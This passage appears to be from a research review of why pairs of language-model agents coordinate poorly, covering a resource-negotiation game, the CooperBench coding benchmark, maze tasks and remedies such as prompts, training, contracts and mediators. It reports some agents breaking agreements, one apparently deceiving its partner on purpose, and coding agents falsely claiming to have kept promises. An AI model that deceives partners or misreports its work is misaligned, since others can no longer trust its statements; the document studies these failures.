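At a ratio of 0.5, a mediocre plan that works is worth more than an average round, so it makes sense to keep it. At 1.0, a pair would usually gain by negotiating again. Yet the agents repeated a suboptimal plan more often at 1.0 (46.0% of the time) than at 0.5 (28.3%). The comparison is rough, because pairs that get stuck may be facing harder scenarios than average, but it suggests that repeating such plans does the most harm when the agents have the least to argue about.

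Most pairs that missed the optimum tried a different plan. In every condition, most misses came either in the first round or when the pair had changed its purchases after an earlier miss. Finding a better plan was at least as much of a problem as being willing to look for one.

### Taking turns

In gen_017, alternating between (9, 6) and (6, 9) gives each agent an average of 7.5 points per round, compared with 6 if both play safe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people playing a repeated battle of the sexes typically alternated, while GPT-4 kept choosing the option that favored it. Prompting GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own significantly improved its coordination.

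The low alternation rate in the Stanford game, 16.3% of adjacent rounds, seems to fit this pattern, but the way it was measured lowers it. In half of the games with fixed projects, one agent forgot everything after each round, so the pair could not agree on a rotation. The measure also records no change between two tied rounds. An overdraw is a tie at zero, and an optimal round at a ratio of 1.0 is normally a tie too, because the designers aimed to give both agents the same solo maximum. A better measure would cover only pairs that stayed together and scenarios where the best allocation gives one agent more than the other. Until someone reports that figure, the evidence that these models neglect a useful strategy is suggestive at best.

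### Splitting things equally

An equal split is an obvious focal point because agents can choose it without knowing anything about either agent's projects. Both agents requested the same amount of a resource in 12.5% of Stanford rounds, and 48.8% of those rounds were suboptimal. These suboptimal rounds, which Yao and colleagues call "perfunctory fairness", make up 6.1% of all rounds, so they can explain at most about an eighth of the misses.

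It is unclear whether equal splits do worse than other plans, because "suboptimal" may or may not include overdraws here. If it does, rounds overall fail 48% of the time, almost as often as rounds with equal splits. If it doesn't, the overall rate is about 32%, and equal splits look worse.

The published projects allow a more direct check. For the four scenarios with the sharpest conflict, this table gives the best result a pair can reach if it divides the contested resources equally:

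| Scenario | Each agent gets | Rewards | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| gen_053 | 5 wood | (6, 6) | 100% |
| gen_104 | 5 wood | (11, 10) | 100% |
| gen_062 | 5 wood and 5 stone | (9, 9) | 95% |
| gen_012 | 5 stone | (9, 13) | 76% |

The average is 93%, far above the 68% that pairs achieved at this ratio. The agents would still have to agree on their other purchases (in gen_104, both can use the gold), but a pair that reliably split the contested resource would do well.

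When interests are compatible, dividing the resources by type can earn more than splitting each one equally. In gen_006, at a ratio of 1.0, one agent can earn 20 points by taking all the stone while the other earns 20 by taking all the wood. If each takes at most half of each resource, they can earn no more than 28 points between them, or 70% of the maximum. Yao and colleagues' automated judge found an agreed division by type in 43.9% of optimal rounds, but in only 7.9% of rounds that missed the optimum without an overdraw. The label requires both agents to stick to the division, so the definition itself produces some of this difference.

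A pair can discuss a better plan and still settle on an equal split, as happened in one recorded round. One agent asked for 6 of the 10 units of stone. Its partner also wanted 6 and explained that it could then earn 18 points. The first agent suggested 5 each as a middle ground, and the partner accepted. The figures match gen_012, where either original proposal would have earned the pair 27 points and the compromise could earn at most 22.

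The trade described earlier, in which two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B, tests this habit more cleanly. If the first agent gets $a$ units of A and $b$ units of B, the total reward is

$$2a + b + (100-a) + 2(100-b) = 300 + a - b.$$

An equal split of both goods therefore earns 300 of a possible 400, or 75%, and the pair gains only if the first agent gives up some of B for more of A. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* describes this test and reports results for only two small Llama models, with 30 negotiations per condition. When the agents negotiated freely, their deals averaged 75% efficiency with one model and 76% with the other, so on average they gained almost nothing by trading. Individual deals varied by about 10 percentage points around the average, so they were not all equal splits. The prompt asked only for a division that both agents found acceptable, and an equal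 split satisfies that. Making the agents use a fixed format for offers raised the larger model's average to 84% but left the smaller one's at 76%.

In gen_006 and in this trade, an equal split leaves both agents worse off than they could be, so it is hard to defend except as a way to save effort. Yao and colleagues connect early agreement to the linguist Herbert Clark's "principle of least collaborative effort", which says that speakers try to minimise the work they do together. Their agents have only five messages each and lose everything if they overdraw, so agreeing quickly helps them.

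In gen_012, fairness is a more plausible motive, since the equal split is envy-free and none of the Pareto-optimal outcomes are. Agents mentioned fairness in 17.4% of rounds, including roughly 23% of those that missed the optimum and 11.9% of those that reached it. But equal splits that missed the optimum became much rarer when Qwen and GPT-5 Mini could see both project lists. Agents that cared about equal shares for their own sake would have had no reason to stop splitting equally, so these two models probably did so because they did not know what their partner needed.

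## Keeping an agreement until the decision

In the Stanford game, a pair can find a good plan, explicitly agree on it and still lose the round, because each agent submits its own order and the software does not compare that order with what the agent said.

### Shared intention

The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that two people need more than agreement in words to share an intention. Suppose each intends that they paint a house together, but one intends to paint it all red and the other all blue, and neither will compromise. They have a common goal but not the kind of shared intention that leads to cooperation. In Bratman's account, each person must intend that they do the job together, their individual plans must fit together, and both must know all this. Their reasons may differ; one may want a nicer house and the other the company. Two agents that each pursue their own reward can therefore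 share an intention if each intends to carry out its part of the same plan.

*When Plans Collide* (2026), another paper on the Stanford game, draws on this account to divide joint planning into three stages:

- Mutual responsiveness: each agent learns what it needs to know about its partner.
- Joint plan formation: the agents negotiate one plan and commit to it, instead of making two separate plans.
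- Subplan execution: each agent's actions stay in line with the plan until the decision.

The paper finds failures at every stage and describes the stages as a pipeline, in which too little disclosure leaves the agents without information they need for planning. Execution seems to depend less on disclosure. In the transparent games, where Qwen and GPT-5 Mini could both see the two project lists, the share of rounds in which an agent broke a commitment fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%.

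Bratman also treated an individual's intentions as commitments. In *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020) illustrate this idea with a household robot called Bobby. Bobby goes out for beer, turns back when someone asks it to clean the house, and stops cleaning when someone else asks it to clear snow from a car. It finishes nothing because each new request displaces the last. They conclude that Bobby should store its commitments and use them as assumptions when planning further. They also require that an agent not intend an action while believing that its conditions will not hold. An agent in the Stanford game breaks this rule if it orders all 10 units of wood while believing that its partner will buy 2.

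### How often agents break their word

Yao and colleagues' automated judge applies the label "agreement abandonment" when an agent publicly commits to something and then does something materially different without first telling its partner. The judge applied it in 492 of the 2,880 rounds.

| How the round ended | Share with a broken commitment |
|---|---|
| Joint optimum | 7.4% |
| Below the optimum, no overdraw | 20.8% |
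| Overdraw | 41.7% |
| All rounds | 17.1% |

Combined with the overall results, these figures show that about 38% of rounds with a broken commitment ended in an overdraw, compared with 11% of other rounds, and 23% reached the optimum, compared with 58%. If broken commitments caused the whole difference, eliminating them would raise the overall optimum rate from 52% to 58% and cut overdraws from 15.7% to 11%, but most of the gap would remain. The improvement may be even smaller, since agents probably break commitments more often in harder scenarios.

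In 66.4% of the rounds that missed the optimum without an overdraw, the judge found that an agent had retreated to a poor but safe purchase because competing for a better one seemed risky.

The label's name is also misleading, because the label does not require an agreement. One agent's statement is enough if the partner could plan around it, and under the judge's instructions, "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" counts as such a statement. Yao and colleagues illustrate the label with an example in which the resources are silicon, fiber and quantum. In its private reasoning, one agent complains that its partner lied in the previous round. It then tells its partner that it is leaning toward fiber, but buys 9 silicon and 3 quantum. The partner buys 5 silicon and 4 quantum, so together they exceed the supply of both resources. The agents had not agreed on anything, and the first one seems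 to have misled its partner on purpose.

### How well the labels match human judgement

Yao and colleagues developed the labels by having a language model suggest patterns in the transcripts. They grouped similar suggestions and then reduced them to a final list by hand. Gemini 3.1 Pro applied most of the labels, and Claude Opus 4.6 applied three that needed more detailed instructions. The researchers then compared the models' labels with human annotations of 40 rounds from 10 games.

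| Label | Share found by humans | Share found by the judge | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening language | 5.0% | 7.5% | 0.79 |
| Retreat to a safe purchase | 42.5% | 47.5% | 0.70 |
| Appeal to fairness | 20.0% | 27.5% | 0.66 |
| Broken commitment | 20.0% | 22.5% | 0.63 |
| Misaligned mental models | 40.0% | 37.5% | 0.53 |
| Agreed division by type | 10.0% | 7.5% | 0.53 |
| Volunteered project details | 50.0% | 72.5% | 0.45 |
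| Recovery from a misunderstanding | 15.0% | 40.0% | 0.30 |

The label for broken commitments is among the more reliable ones. In a check of 40 rounds, humans marked a broken commitment in 8 and the judge marked one in 9. Their kappa of 0.63 implies that both marked the same 6 rounds, so a third of the judge's positive labels were wrong by the human standard. The true error rate for positive labels could be much lower or higher, because this estimate rests on only 9 cases.

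The judge also saw how every round ended. If seeing an overdraw made it search more carefully for a broken promise, the gap between 41.7% and 7.4% is overstated. Running the judge again with the results hidden would show whether this happened.

### A proposer that starts its calculation again

Yao and colleagues describe two recurring patterns in the transcripts they read. In the first, which they call "proposer amnesia", an agent makes an offer, its partner accepts, and the agent then works out its purchase from scratch. Their example is the round on gen_062 in which an agreement worth 18 points ended in an overdraw.

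GPT-5 Mini had suggested that each agent take 5 stone. The other agent noticed in its private reasoning that it would waste 4, because its best project, worth 9 points, needs only 1 stone. So it proposed 2 stone and 8 wood for itself and 8 stone and 2 wood for GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5 Mini checked the offer against its projects, its budget and the supply, then repeated the quantities, accepted and submitted its order.

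The software then told the proposer that its partner had finished and asked what it wanted to buy, without mentioning the agreement. The proposer began its reasoning by saying that it had to decide quickly, although there was no time limit. It listed its projects again and found that 2 stone and 10 wood would cost 13 and let it run the best project twice, for 18 points. To check that enough stone was left, it assumed that its partner had taken "around 5-8 stone as discussed". It didn't check whether enough wood was left, called the plan "excellent if supply allows it" and ordered all 10 wood.

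Yao and colleagues write that this reasoning contains no reference to the agreement, which is not quite right, because the figures of 5 and 8 stone come from GPT-5 Mini's first suggestion and from the final deal. The agent seems to have retained part of the conversation but not the 2 wood that its partner had just confirmed. A selfish agent that retained that figure would have kept to 8 wood, because it would certainly have lost 9 points by ordering more unless GPT-5 Mini broke the agreement.

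### A proposer tempted by a better option

In the other pattern, "self-commitment abandonment", the proposer drops its own plan when it notices a more profitable one. The example is the broken agreement on gen_012 mentioned earlier. Qwen offered to take 6 stone and some gold, leaving 4 stone and the wood for Sonnet. Sonnet confirmed that the stone added up to 10 and submitted its order.

Qwen then calculated that 10 stone would let it run its best project three times for 27 points, and wrote that this was "much better than splitting stone", so the split was evidently part of its reasoning. But it also wrote that its partner could still get stone, which was impossible if Qwen took all 10. The two orders came to 14 stone, so Qwen earned nothing instead of 18 points.

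Qwen announced its new purchase in the message it sent with its order, when Sonnet could no longer change its own order. The judge's instructions exclude cases where an agent publicly revises its plan before finalising, so it is unclear whether this round fits the label.

### Forgetting or defecting

Yao and colleagues suggest that models fail at what they call referential binding, which is connecting a resource and a quantity to the commitment the model made about them. In a simple case of binding, a model reads that Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie, and then answers who loves pie. Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues have studied how language models do this internally. Negotiation requires more, because an agent has to keep track of how much of each resource goes to whom as offers and counteroffers change the allocation.

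The round on gen_062 fits this explanation fairly well. Qwen's round on gen_012 fits it only in part, since Qwen remembered the split and chose to abandon it. The false announcement about fiber hardly fits at all. The transparent games do not settle the matter either. Agents broke commitments about as often when they had more facts, which is to be expected whether they forget their commitments or ignore them on purpose.

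When two agents have agreed on a plan that uses up a resource, one gains by taking more than its agreed share only if the other takes less. Deliberate defection is still plausible, because each agent pursues its own reward, but an agent that breaks such an agreement for gain has usually also made a mistake.

To see how common each pattern is, researchers could read the private reasoning from the 492 rounds and count how often the agent recalls its commitment and rejects it, recalls it incorrectly, or never mentions it. Yao and colleagues have released the transcripts but do not report such a count. An agent's written reasoning may leave out things that influenced its choice, so an agent that never mentions an agreement has not necessarily forgotten it.

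The rate of broken commitments at a compatibility ratio of 1.0 would be more informative. If a plan gives both agents their solo maximum, neither can gain by breaking it, so any broken commitment there must be an error. The published figures break this rate down by how rounds ended but not by ratio. The test should exclude agreements that gave an agent less than its maximum, because that agent might still gain by breaking them. Timing could also help distinguish calculation from forgetting. In games with a constant partner, a calculating agent has less to lose from breaking its word in the last of the four rounds, when its partner can no longer retaliate, so deliberate breaches should be more common then. Forgetting should not follow that pattern. Checking whether agents take more than they promised would not help, because an agent that recalculates from its own projects will also tend to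 take more.

Researchers could test the binding explanation directly by experimenting on a model's internal activity. They could take two conversations that differ only in the agreed amount, copy the relevant activity from one into the other just before the purchase, and see whether the purchase changes to match. If it does, the model has kept the amount and uses it. If they can detect the amount inside the model but the purchase doesn't match it, forgetting is not the problem. These experiments require access to the model's weights, and Yao and colleagues leave them to future work. Asking an agent to restate the agreement before it buys would be an easier test, and might also help it keep the agreement.

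### Coding agents with little reason to defect

Agents also break commitments when they have nothing obvious to gain. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. Each agent has to add a different feature to the same program. Both features require changes to the same or related code, but they are compatible, and the researchers wrote a joint solution for every set of features to prove it. They also told the agents in the prompt that they must prevent conflicts between their changes.

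The agents work at the same time in separate copies of the program. They can message each other at any point but cannot see each other's code, and each can take up to 100 actions. Software then merges their changes, using a small trained model to resolve trivial clashes such as formatting differences. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. In the solo baseline, one agent adds both features. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

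| Model | Alone | In a pair | Share of solo successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |
| All five | 32% | 17% | 46% |

Accounts of the study give different figures for this loss. The abstract of the January 2026 paper reports that success rates are 30% lower on average in pairs, as does the workshop version of *CooperBench*, which counts 600 tasks. The January paper's introduction says that GPT-5 and Sonnet do around 50% worse in pairs, and its appendix gives an average loss of 41% after adjusting for task difficulty. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), senior author Diyi Yang says that the best agents lose "nearly half their capability".

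The figures of 41% and nearly half are consistent with the table, but 30% is too low as an average. The two success rates differ by 15 percentage points, which is 46% of the solo rate. The abstract of the October 2026 Conference on Language Modeling version gives the loss as "at least 30%", which is correct but understates it.

In that version, Khatua and colleagues add two results that strengthen the solo comparison. The best models still failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could add its own feature alone, so the difficulty of the coding does not explain these failures. Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with about three out of ten for the agents, so people can evidently split the work and merge it afterwards.

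### Promises in code

To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each one a main cause.

| Cause | What went wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | An agent explained what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if it were not | 42% |
| Commitment | An agent did not do what it had promised | 32% |
| Communication | The agents did not share plans or answer questions | 26% |

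These shares correspond to 21, 16 and 13 of the 50 runs. With a sample this small, the true share for commitment could be from about 21% to 46%, so the order of the three causes is uncertain. Khatua and colleagues report that an automated judge matched human experts in 48 of 50 cases, but it was identifying visible symptoms, such as duplicated work, from a separate list. They assigned the causes by hand and do not report how well different readers agreed.

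In one case, an agent promised to add two new settings to a program and later reported that it had added both. The merged program contained only one, and the tests failed. The agent's partner could not check the claim because it could not see the agent's copy of the program. But missing code does not always mean that an agent broke its promise. In another run, one agent wrote its part, but its partner rewrote the same section and the merge dropped the first agent's work without warning.

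These failures make it less likely that selfish calculation explains all broken commitments, but they are only partly comparable to those in the Stanford game. A coding agent may have to remember a promise over dozens of actions, while an agent in the Stanford game made its agreement only a few messages earlier. Some coding agents also falsely reported that they had kept a promise, which is different from forgetting it.

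Some agents ignored their partner's plans even after an explicit warning. One agent warned its partner that their changes would conflict if they both added the same section of code. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part. The merge kept the partner's incorrect version, and the first agent's tests failed.

Talking helped these pairs much less than it helped pairs in the Stanford game. They succeeded in an average of 17.1% of tasks with messages and 17.6% without. Messages did reduce direct clashes between the two sets of changes. Clashes occurred in 29.4% of runs that began with a message about plans and 51.5% of the others. Khatua and colleagues explain that agents used messages to agree on where each would edit but often neglected what the code should do.

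In one run, two agents each had to add an option to a function that sorts items into groups. One option controlled whether capital letters mattered, and by default they were not supposed to matter. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers and the order of edits. The first agent set the default correctly. The second reported the opposite default in a status message, and neither agent noticed the difference.

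## What narrows the gap

Researchers have tried to narrow the gap by changing the agents' prompts, speaking order, training and rules. If a remedy aimed at one cause closes much of the gap, that cause probably matters. If it changes little, either the cause is unimportant or the remedy failed to remove it.

### Asking agents to share, or to think about each other

Yao and colleagues tested two additions to the prompt on Qwen 3.5 Flash paired with Sonnet 4.5, at a compatibility ratio of 0.5. The first instructs both agents to begin each round by sharing their projects' names, requirements and rewards and asking for the partner's. The second instructs them to reason about the partner's goals, the resources it needs and where the two agents' interests clash. They tested each addition in 20 games.

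| Prompt | Overdraw rate | Optimum rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.7% | 20.7% |
| Share your projects first | 17.5% | 28.8% |
| Reason about the partner | not reported | 16.3% |

Twenty games contain only 80 rounds. Even if the rounds were independent, the optimum rate with sharing would be little more than one standard error above the ordinary rate, and the rate with reasoning would be less than one standard error below it. The drop in overdraws is about two standard errors, so it is harder to attribute to chance. Like the transparent games, this experiment suggests that missing facts cause some overdraws but only a small share of the missed optima.

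Yao and colleagues suggest that the second prompt made agents deliberate too much and distracted them from their own plans. Its wording may also have encouraged hard bargaining when interests conflicted, because it asked each agent how it could use its understanding of the partner "to inform your strategy". A similar prompt had helped Gemini avoid deadlocks in the dining philosophers game, where an agent gained nothing by blocking the others.

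Neither prompt deals with broken commitments or with pairs that repeat a mediocre plan. The software gives agents the highest possible joint total only after the last round. Giving it after every round would show whether pairs repeat mediocre plans because they don't know a better one exists.

### Adding the missing steps to the prompt

Sun and colleagues wrote one instruction for each of the four steps that failed conversations tended to lack: grounded claims, questions to the partner, a combined statement and recomputation. They added all four to the pairs' prompt, then tested versions that each left one out. The table shows the percentage of the collaboration tax that each version removed, with the half-width of its 95% confidence interval.

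| Instructions | Spatial | Relational | Constraint | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 27.1 ± 12.3 | 41.4 ± 38.0 | 52.5 ± 32.3 | 38.3 ± 14.1 |
| Without grounded claims | 37.3 ± 16.2 | −2.4 ± 25.4 | 45.6 ± 35.3 | 27.7 ± 15.1 |
| Without questions | 12.1 ± 26.0 | 18.4 ± 21.2 | 28.2 ± 20.5 | 18.4 ± 13.4 |
| Without a combined statement | 30.3 ± 9.9 | 27.5 ± 36.8 | 55.2 ± 22.1 | 36.3 ± 13.5 |
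| Without recomputation | 2.3 ± 12.5 | 2.8 ± 37.5 | 29.4 ± 25.6 | 9.9 ± 13.4 |

All four instructions together raised the pairs' average score by 0.079. Since nothing else changed, this is good evidence that the way agents converse causes part of the loss.

Sun and colleagues conclude that each family of puzzles has its own bottleneck: recomputation for spatial puzzles, grounded claims for relational ones and questions for constraint puzzles. The intervals support this only for spatial puzzles. Leaving out recomputation hurt performance almost as much as leaving out grounded claims on relational puzzles, and almost as much as leaving out questions on constraint puzzles. Recomputation also matters most across all puzzles, since the other three instructions closed only 10% of the gap without it.

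Correlations in transcripts can mislead. The absence of a combined statement was the best single predictor of a large tax, yet removing the instruction to write one hardly changed the result, possibly because an agent that has to recompute the answer needs to write out the combined facts anyway.

Some of the tax that recomputation removes may simply come from a difference between the two tests. The lone model always gets a prompt to review its answer, while an ordinary pair gets none. The recomputation instruction gives the pair a similar check.

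### Letting the stronger model speak first

Davidson and colleagues found that when two different models share a maze, which one speaks first can matter a great deal. The table gives some of their weighted outcomes.

| Stronger model | Weaker model | Stronger one opens | Weaker one opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Grok 3 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 nano | 0.82 | 0.73 |
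| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.54 | 0.58 |

When o3 sends the first message, it proposes a coordinate system, gives the location of the start, requests the missing squares and suggests what to do next. When GPT-4.1 mini sends the first message, o3 partly copies its partner's style. It still proposes coordinates, but it plans only the next few moves and no longer tries to establish the whole map.

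In a method they call relay inference, the researchers had o3 start a conversation with a weak model, then replaced o3 with a second copy of the weak model after 2, 4, 6 or 8 messages. They also tested the reverse, starting with two copies of the weak model and replacing one with o3 at the same points. The weak models were GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and each combination was run at least 100 times.

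A single message from o3 before the earliest handover was enough to raise both weak models' scores substantially. The longer two weak copies had talked before o3 stepped in, the less it helped.

The earliest handover is the most informative. When o3 writes its first message, it has seen only half of the maze, so it cannot tell its partner the route. The improvement must come from what the message establishes, such as which number stands for the row. A handover after eight messages is harder to interpret, because o3 has written four of them and may have solved part of the maze itself.

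A weaker model can be a better opener than a stronger one. Gemini 2.5 Pro often wrote short messages, which worked with copies of itself but less well with weaker partners. Gemini 2.5 Flash is weaker but wordier, and it scored 0.71 when it opened a conversation with Flash-Lite, compared with 0.54 when Pro opened. In Sun and colleagues' puzzles, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano did slightly better when nano spoke first.

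Davidson and colleagues also labelled 50 conversations from each of 53 pairings. They scored whether and how early the agents agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps and merged them. Pairings that scored higher on this groundwork did better (correlation 0.69). Planning more than three moves ahead made no detectable difference when agents had done none of the groundwork, but was associated with a weighted outcome about 0.24 higher when they had done all of it. Stronger models are better at both the groundwork and the mazes, and statistical controls may not fully separate the two. The relay experiment is better evidence because it changes the opening and leaves the same weak models to finish.

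### Written principles against arbitrary conventions

In the maze, one agent can propose a convention and the other can adopt it. Hayler and colleagues look for a remedy for cases where agents cannot do this. They suggest that separate developers agree on a short text of general principles, called a coordination-friendly definition, and put it in every agent's prompt. The text does not mention any particular game.

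Under the handwritten version of the instructions, agents must avoid actions that depend on an arbitrary convention. An agent has to check whether an equivalent convention would work just as well and, if the players are in the same position, whether they could swap roles. In the Cat and Dog game, "on means cat" fails this test because "on means dog" would work just as well. With these instructions in their prompts, agents consistently remove the wall and collect the safe 5 points.

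The text reduced coordination failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It helped less when models wrote programs to play the games, narrowing the difference between self-play and cross-play in only two games, because the programs rarely handled unusual cases.

The researchers also used software to search for a better text. GPT-5.4 proposed versions, and Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs for two of the games. A critic then revised or rejected programs that did not comply with the proposed text. The search favoured texts under which independently written programs worked well together. The result was a one-sentence instruction for agents to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations by the partner, and to avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason.

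That sentence is about a third as long as the handwritten text, and it worked better when Grok played directly instead of writing a program. It also helped modestly when programs by different models played together. For models other than Grok, it did not help programs by the same model coordinate with each other.

Both texts are better at preventing bad assumptions than at producing a shared plan. In games with repeated rounds, the handwritten text made agents keep choosing the safe option when they could have built a convention from experience. In the ten-round Cat and Dog game, pairs without the text did much better than they would have by playing safe. The Stanford agents can announce a plan, so a similar text would probably help them most if it included an instruction to state and confirm exact quantities.

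### Training agents to negotiate

Prompts work only if a model follows them, whereas training can change what it does by default. An early test, *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), had copies of a model negotiate over how to divide books, hats and balls, a task from *Deal or No Deal?*, and repeatedly fine-tuned the model on the conversations that earned high rewards. In separate versions, the two players shared one reward, had partly conflicting rewards or had directly opposed ones. The trained models scored higher with their own copies and with people.

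Newer work often uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that led to high rewards. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trains small models to negotiate for a user in six settings. In one setting, an agent arranging a meeting often accepted whatever slot the other side proposed, without comparing it with better ones, before it was trained. Training raised the share of outcomes with the highest possible value for the user from 16% to 38% and cut the share with no value from 63% to 35%. The trained agent was also more selective, scheduling a meeting in 74% of cases.

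This result suggests that training can reduce hasty acceptance, which resembles what Stanford pairs do when they follow an early proposal. But the training rewards one side's outcome. At a compatibility ratio of 1.0, both agents can earn their maximum, so an agent that looks harder for its own best plan should also help the pair. At 0.5, it might only hold out longer for the larger share. In the study's marketplace setting, agents also learned to protect the limit of what they would accept. This helps when haggling over a price, but an agent that became equally guarded about its projects would make a joint plan harder to find.

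*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains a buyer against a language-model seller. The buyer went through a phase of deadlock before it learned to persuade, and it later did well against stronger sellers it had not met in training. This suggests the skill transfers to new partners, but a better price for the buyer is a worse one for the seller. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) covers self-play training, including on a game in which players exchange five resources that each values privately. Here too, each player tries to maximise the value of its own stock. None of these projects rewards both agents for reaching a computed joint optimum, so they do not show how far training could close the coordination gap.

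Training on too narrow a range of situations can also backfire. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market in which carriers negotiate with shippers. One carrier program, which was not a language model, had trained only on isolated negotiations. It found a shipper 62% of the time in a balanced market, but only 16% of the time when shippers were scarce and it had to compete with other carriers. A version trained against rivals found a partner more than 91% of the time in all three market conditions, but as a shipper it earned less than all eight competing programs in two of them. The researchers traced the low earnings to a mismatch between the inputs it received in training and in the tournament.

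### Binding agreements and mediators

Changing the rules can remove the need for agents to trust each other. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models on four social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by being selfish but all do better if everyone cooperates. In its prisoner's dilemma, the players earn 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other gets nothing.

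A contract can solve this by making a lone defector give its partner 2 points, which leaves the defector with 1 point and the partner with 2. Cooperating then earns a player 2 points whatever the other does, while defecting earns 1.

A mediator chooses for any player that delegates to it. It can commit to cooperating for both players if both delegate, and to defecting for a player that delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other earns 2 by also delegating and at most 1 by acting for itself.

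Each model proposed a contract or a mediator, and all players voted on the proposals before the game. The researchers also tested repeated play with one partner and play with changing partners whose records were visible. The table shows the average payoff on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates.

| Rules | Share of the cooperative gain |
|---|---|
| Original game | 7% |
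| Changing partners, detailed records | 23% |
| Changing partners, simple records | 32% |
| Repeated play with one partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

The prompt told every model to maximise its own points, as in the Stanford game, and the models cooperated far more once the rules made cooperation worthwhile. This is evidence that conflicting interests are one cause of lost reward. A small bonus for sharing also helped o3 in the game where helping carried no penalty, which fits this explanation.

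Both remedies depend on authority. A contract needs someone who can observe the players' actions and collect the payments, and points must be worth the same to both players. A mediator needs no payments, but players have to trust it to carry out its published plan. Neither remedy needs players to report their payoffs honestly in these games, because everyone knows all the payoffs from the start.

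Contracts can also be hard to use. *CoopEval* includes a stag hunt, in which both players do best if they both choose the ambitious option, but a player that chooses it alone does badly. Every mechanism except the contract solved this problem for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

In the Stanford game, a binding agreement would have saved the 18 points that the pair lost in gen_062. If agents could also pay each other, they could choose the lopsided optimum in gen_012 and share the reward. But enforcement cannot improve a poor agreement. The published results imply that if the software had prevented every overdraw, and those rounds had gone as well as the pairs' other rounds at the same ratio, efficiency would have risen from 78% to about 92%, but the optimum rate only from 52% to about 61%.

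### A solver that receives both reports

Both agents could improve the plan by sending their project lists to a program that computes the joint optimum and places the orders. If the lists were accurate, this would completely close the gap in the Stanford game. The agents would also no longer need to coordinate, because the program would have all the facts and make both decisions.

The difficulty is that an agent can gain by exaggerating what a project is worth, as in the earlier example from gen_012. A payment rule based on the work of the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves removes this incentive. Each agent pays an outsider an amount equal to the reward its partner loses because the agent is present.

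Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the agents' rewards under the solver's plan, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their solo maxima, as before. The first agent pays $V_2 - r_2$, so it keeps

$$r_1 - (V_2 - r_2) = (r_1 + r_2) - V_2.$$

The first agent cannot influence $V_2$, which depends only on its partner's report. If the partner reports honestly, the first agent therefore does best when the solver finds the true highest total, and it can ensure that by reporting honestly too. The same holds for the second agent.

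The payments can be large. At the joint optimum, they add up to

$$(V_2 - r_2) + (V_1 - r_1) = C - M,$$

which leaves the agents with $M - (C - M) = 2M - C$. In gen_012, where $C$ is 54 and $M$ is 29, they would pay 25 points and keep only 4 between them. At a compatibility ratio of 0.8 they would keep three-quarters of the joint optimum, and at 1.0 all of it. Under this rule, honesty costs the most when the agents' interests conflict most sharply.

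The solver also needs the authority to place the orders. If it only gave advice, an agent could still recalculate its purchase and take too much, as the proposer in gen_062 did after its partner had accepted.

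## Whether coordination is a separate ability

Several of these remedies recover part of the loss without making the models better at solving the problem alone. Some researchers take this as a sign that coordination is a separate ability. Davidson and colleagues call effective collaboration "a distinct axis of capability", and Yao and colleagues attribute their pairs' failures to "a gap in the ability to coordinate action across turns".

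### The argument by elimination

Yao and colleagues compare ordinary pairs with lone models, with silent pairs and with pairs that can see both project lists. Their case for a separate ability needs the following steps:

- Each model can find the joint optimum alone.
- Pairs of these models often miss it.
- The agents can talk, and giving both of them all the facts does not close the gap.
- Conflicting interests do not account for the rest.
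- Pairs therefore lack something that solo tests do not measure.

The evidence for solo skill is thin because each model had to solve each scenario alone only once. This matters most for the best pairs. At a compatibility ratio of 1.0, Sonnet and GPT-5 Mini together missed the optimum in 8.7% of rounds. A model that failed one solo attempt in ten would still pass this test on most scenarios, so ordinary reasoning errors could explain all of this pair's misses. Such errors are less likely to explain why two copies of Qwen missed the optimum in 56% of rounds. The puzzles of Sun and colleagues provide firmer evidence, since GPT-5 solved them almost perfectly over many solo runs and still did slightly worse in pairs.

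Most of the tested pairs missed the optimum, but two copies of GPT-5 solved almost every maze. So if the failures reflect a missing ability, only some models lack it, and only on some tasks.

The claim about full information is based on one pairing, and those agents may not have seen each other's rewards. Pairs did better in the few games that definitely revealed the rewards, so full information might close more of the gap than the main experiment suggests. In HiddenBench, forcing agents to disclose their information closed nearly all of the gap.

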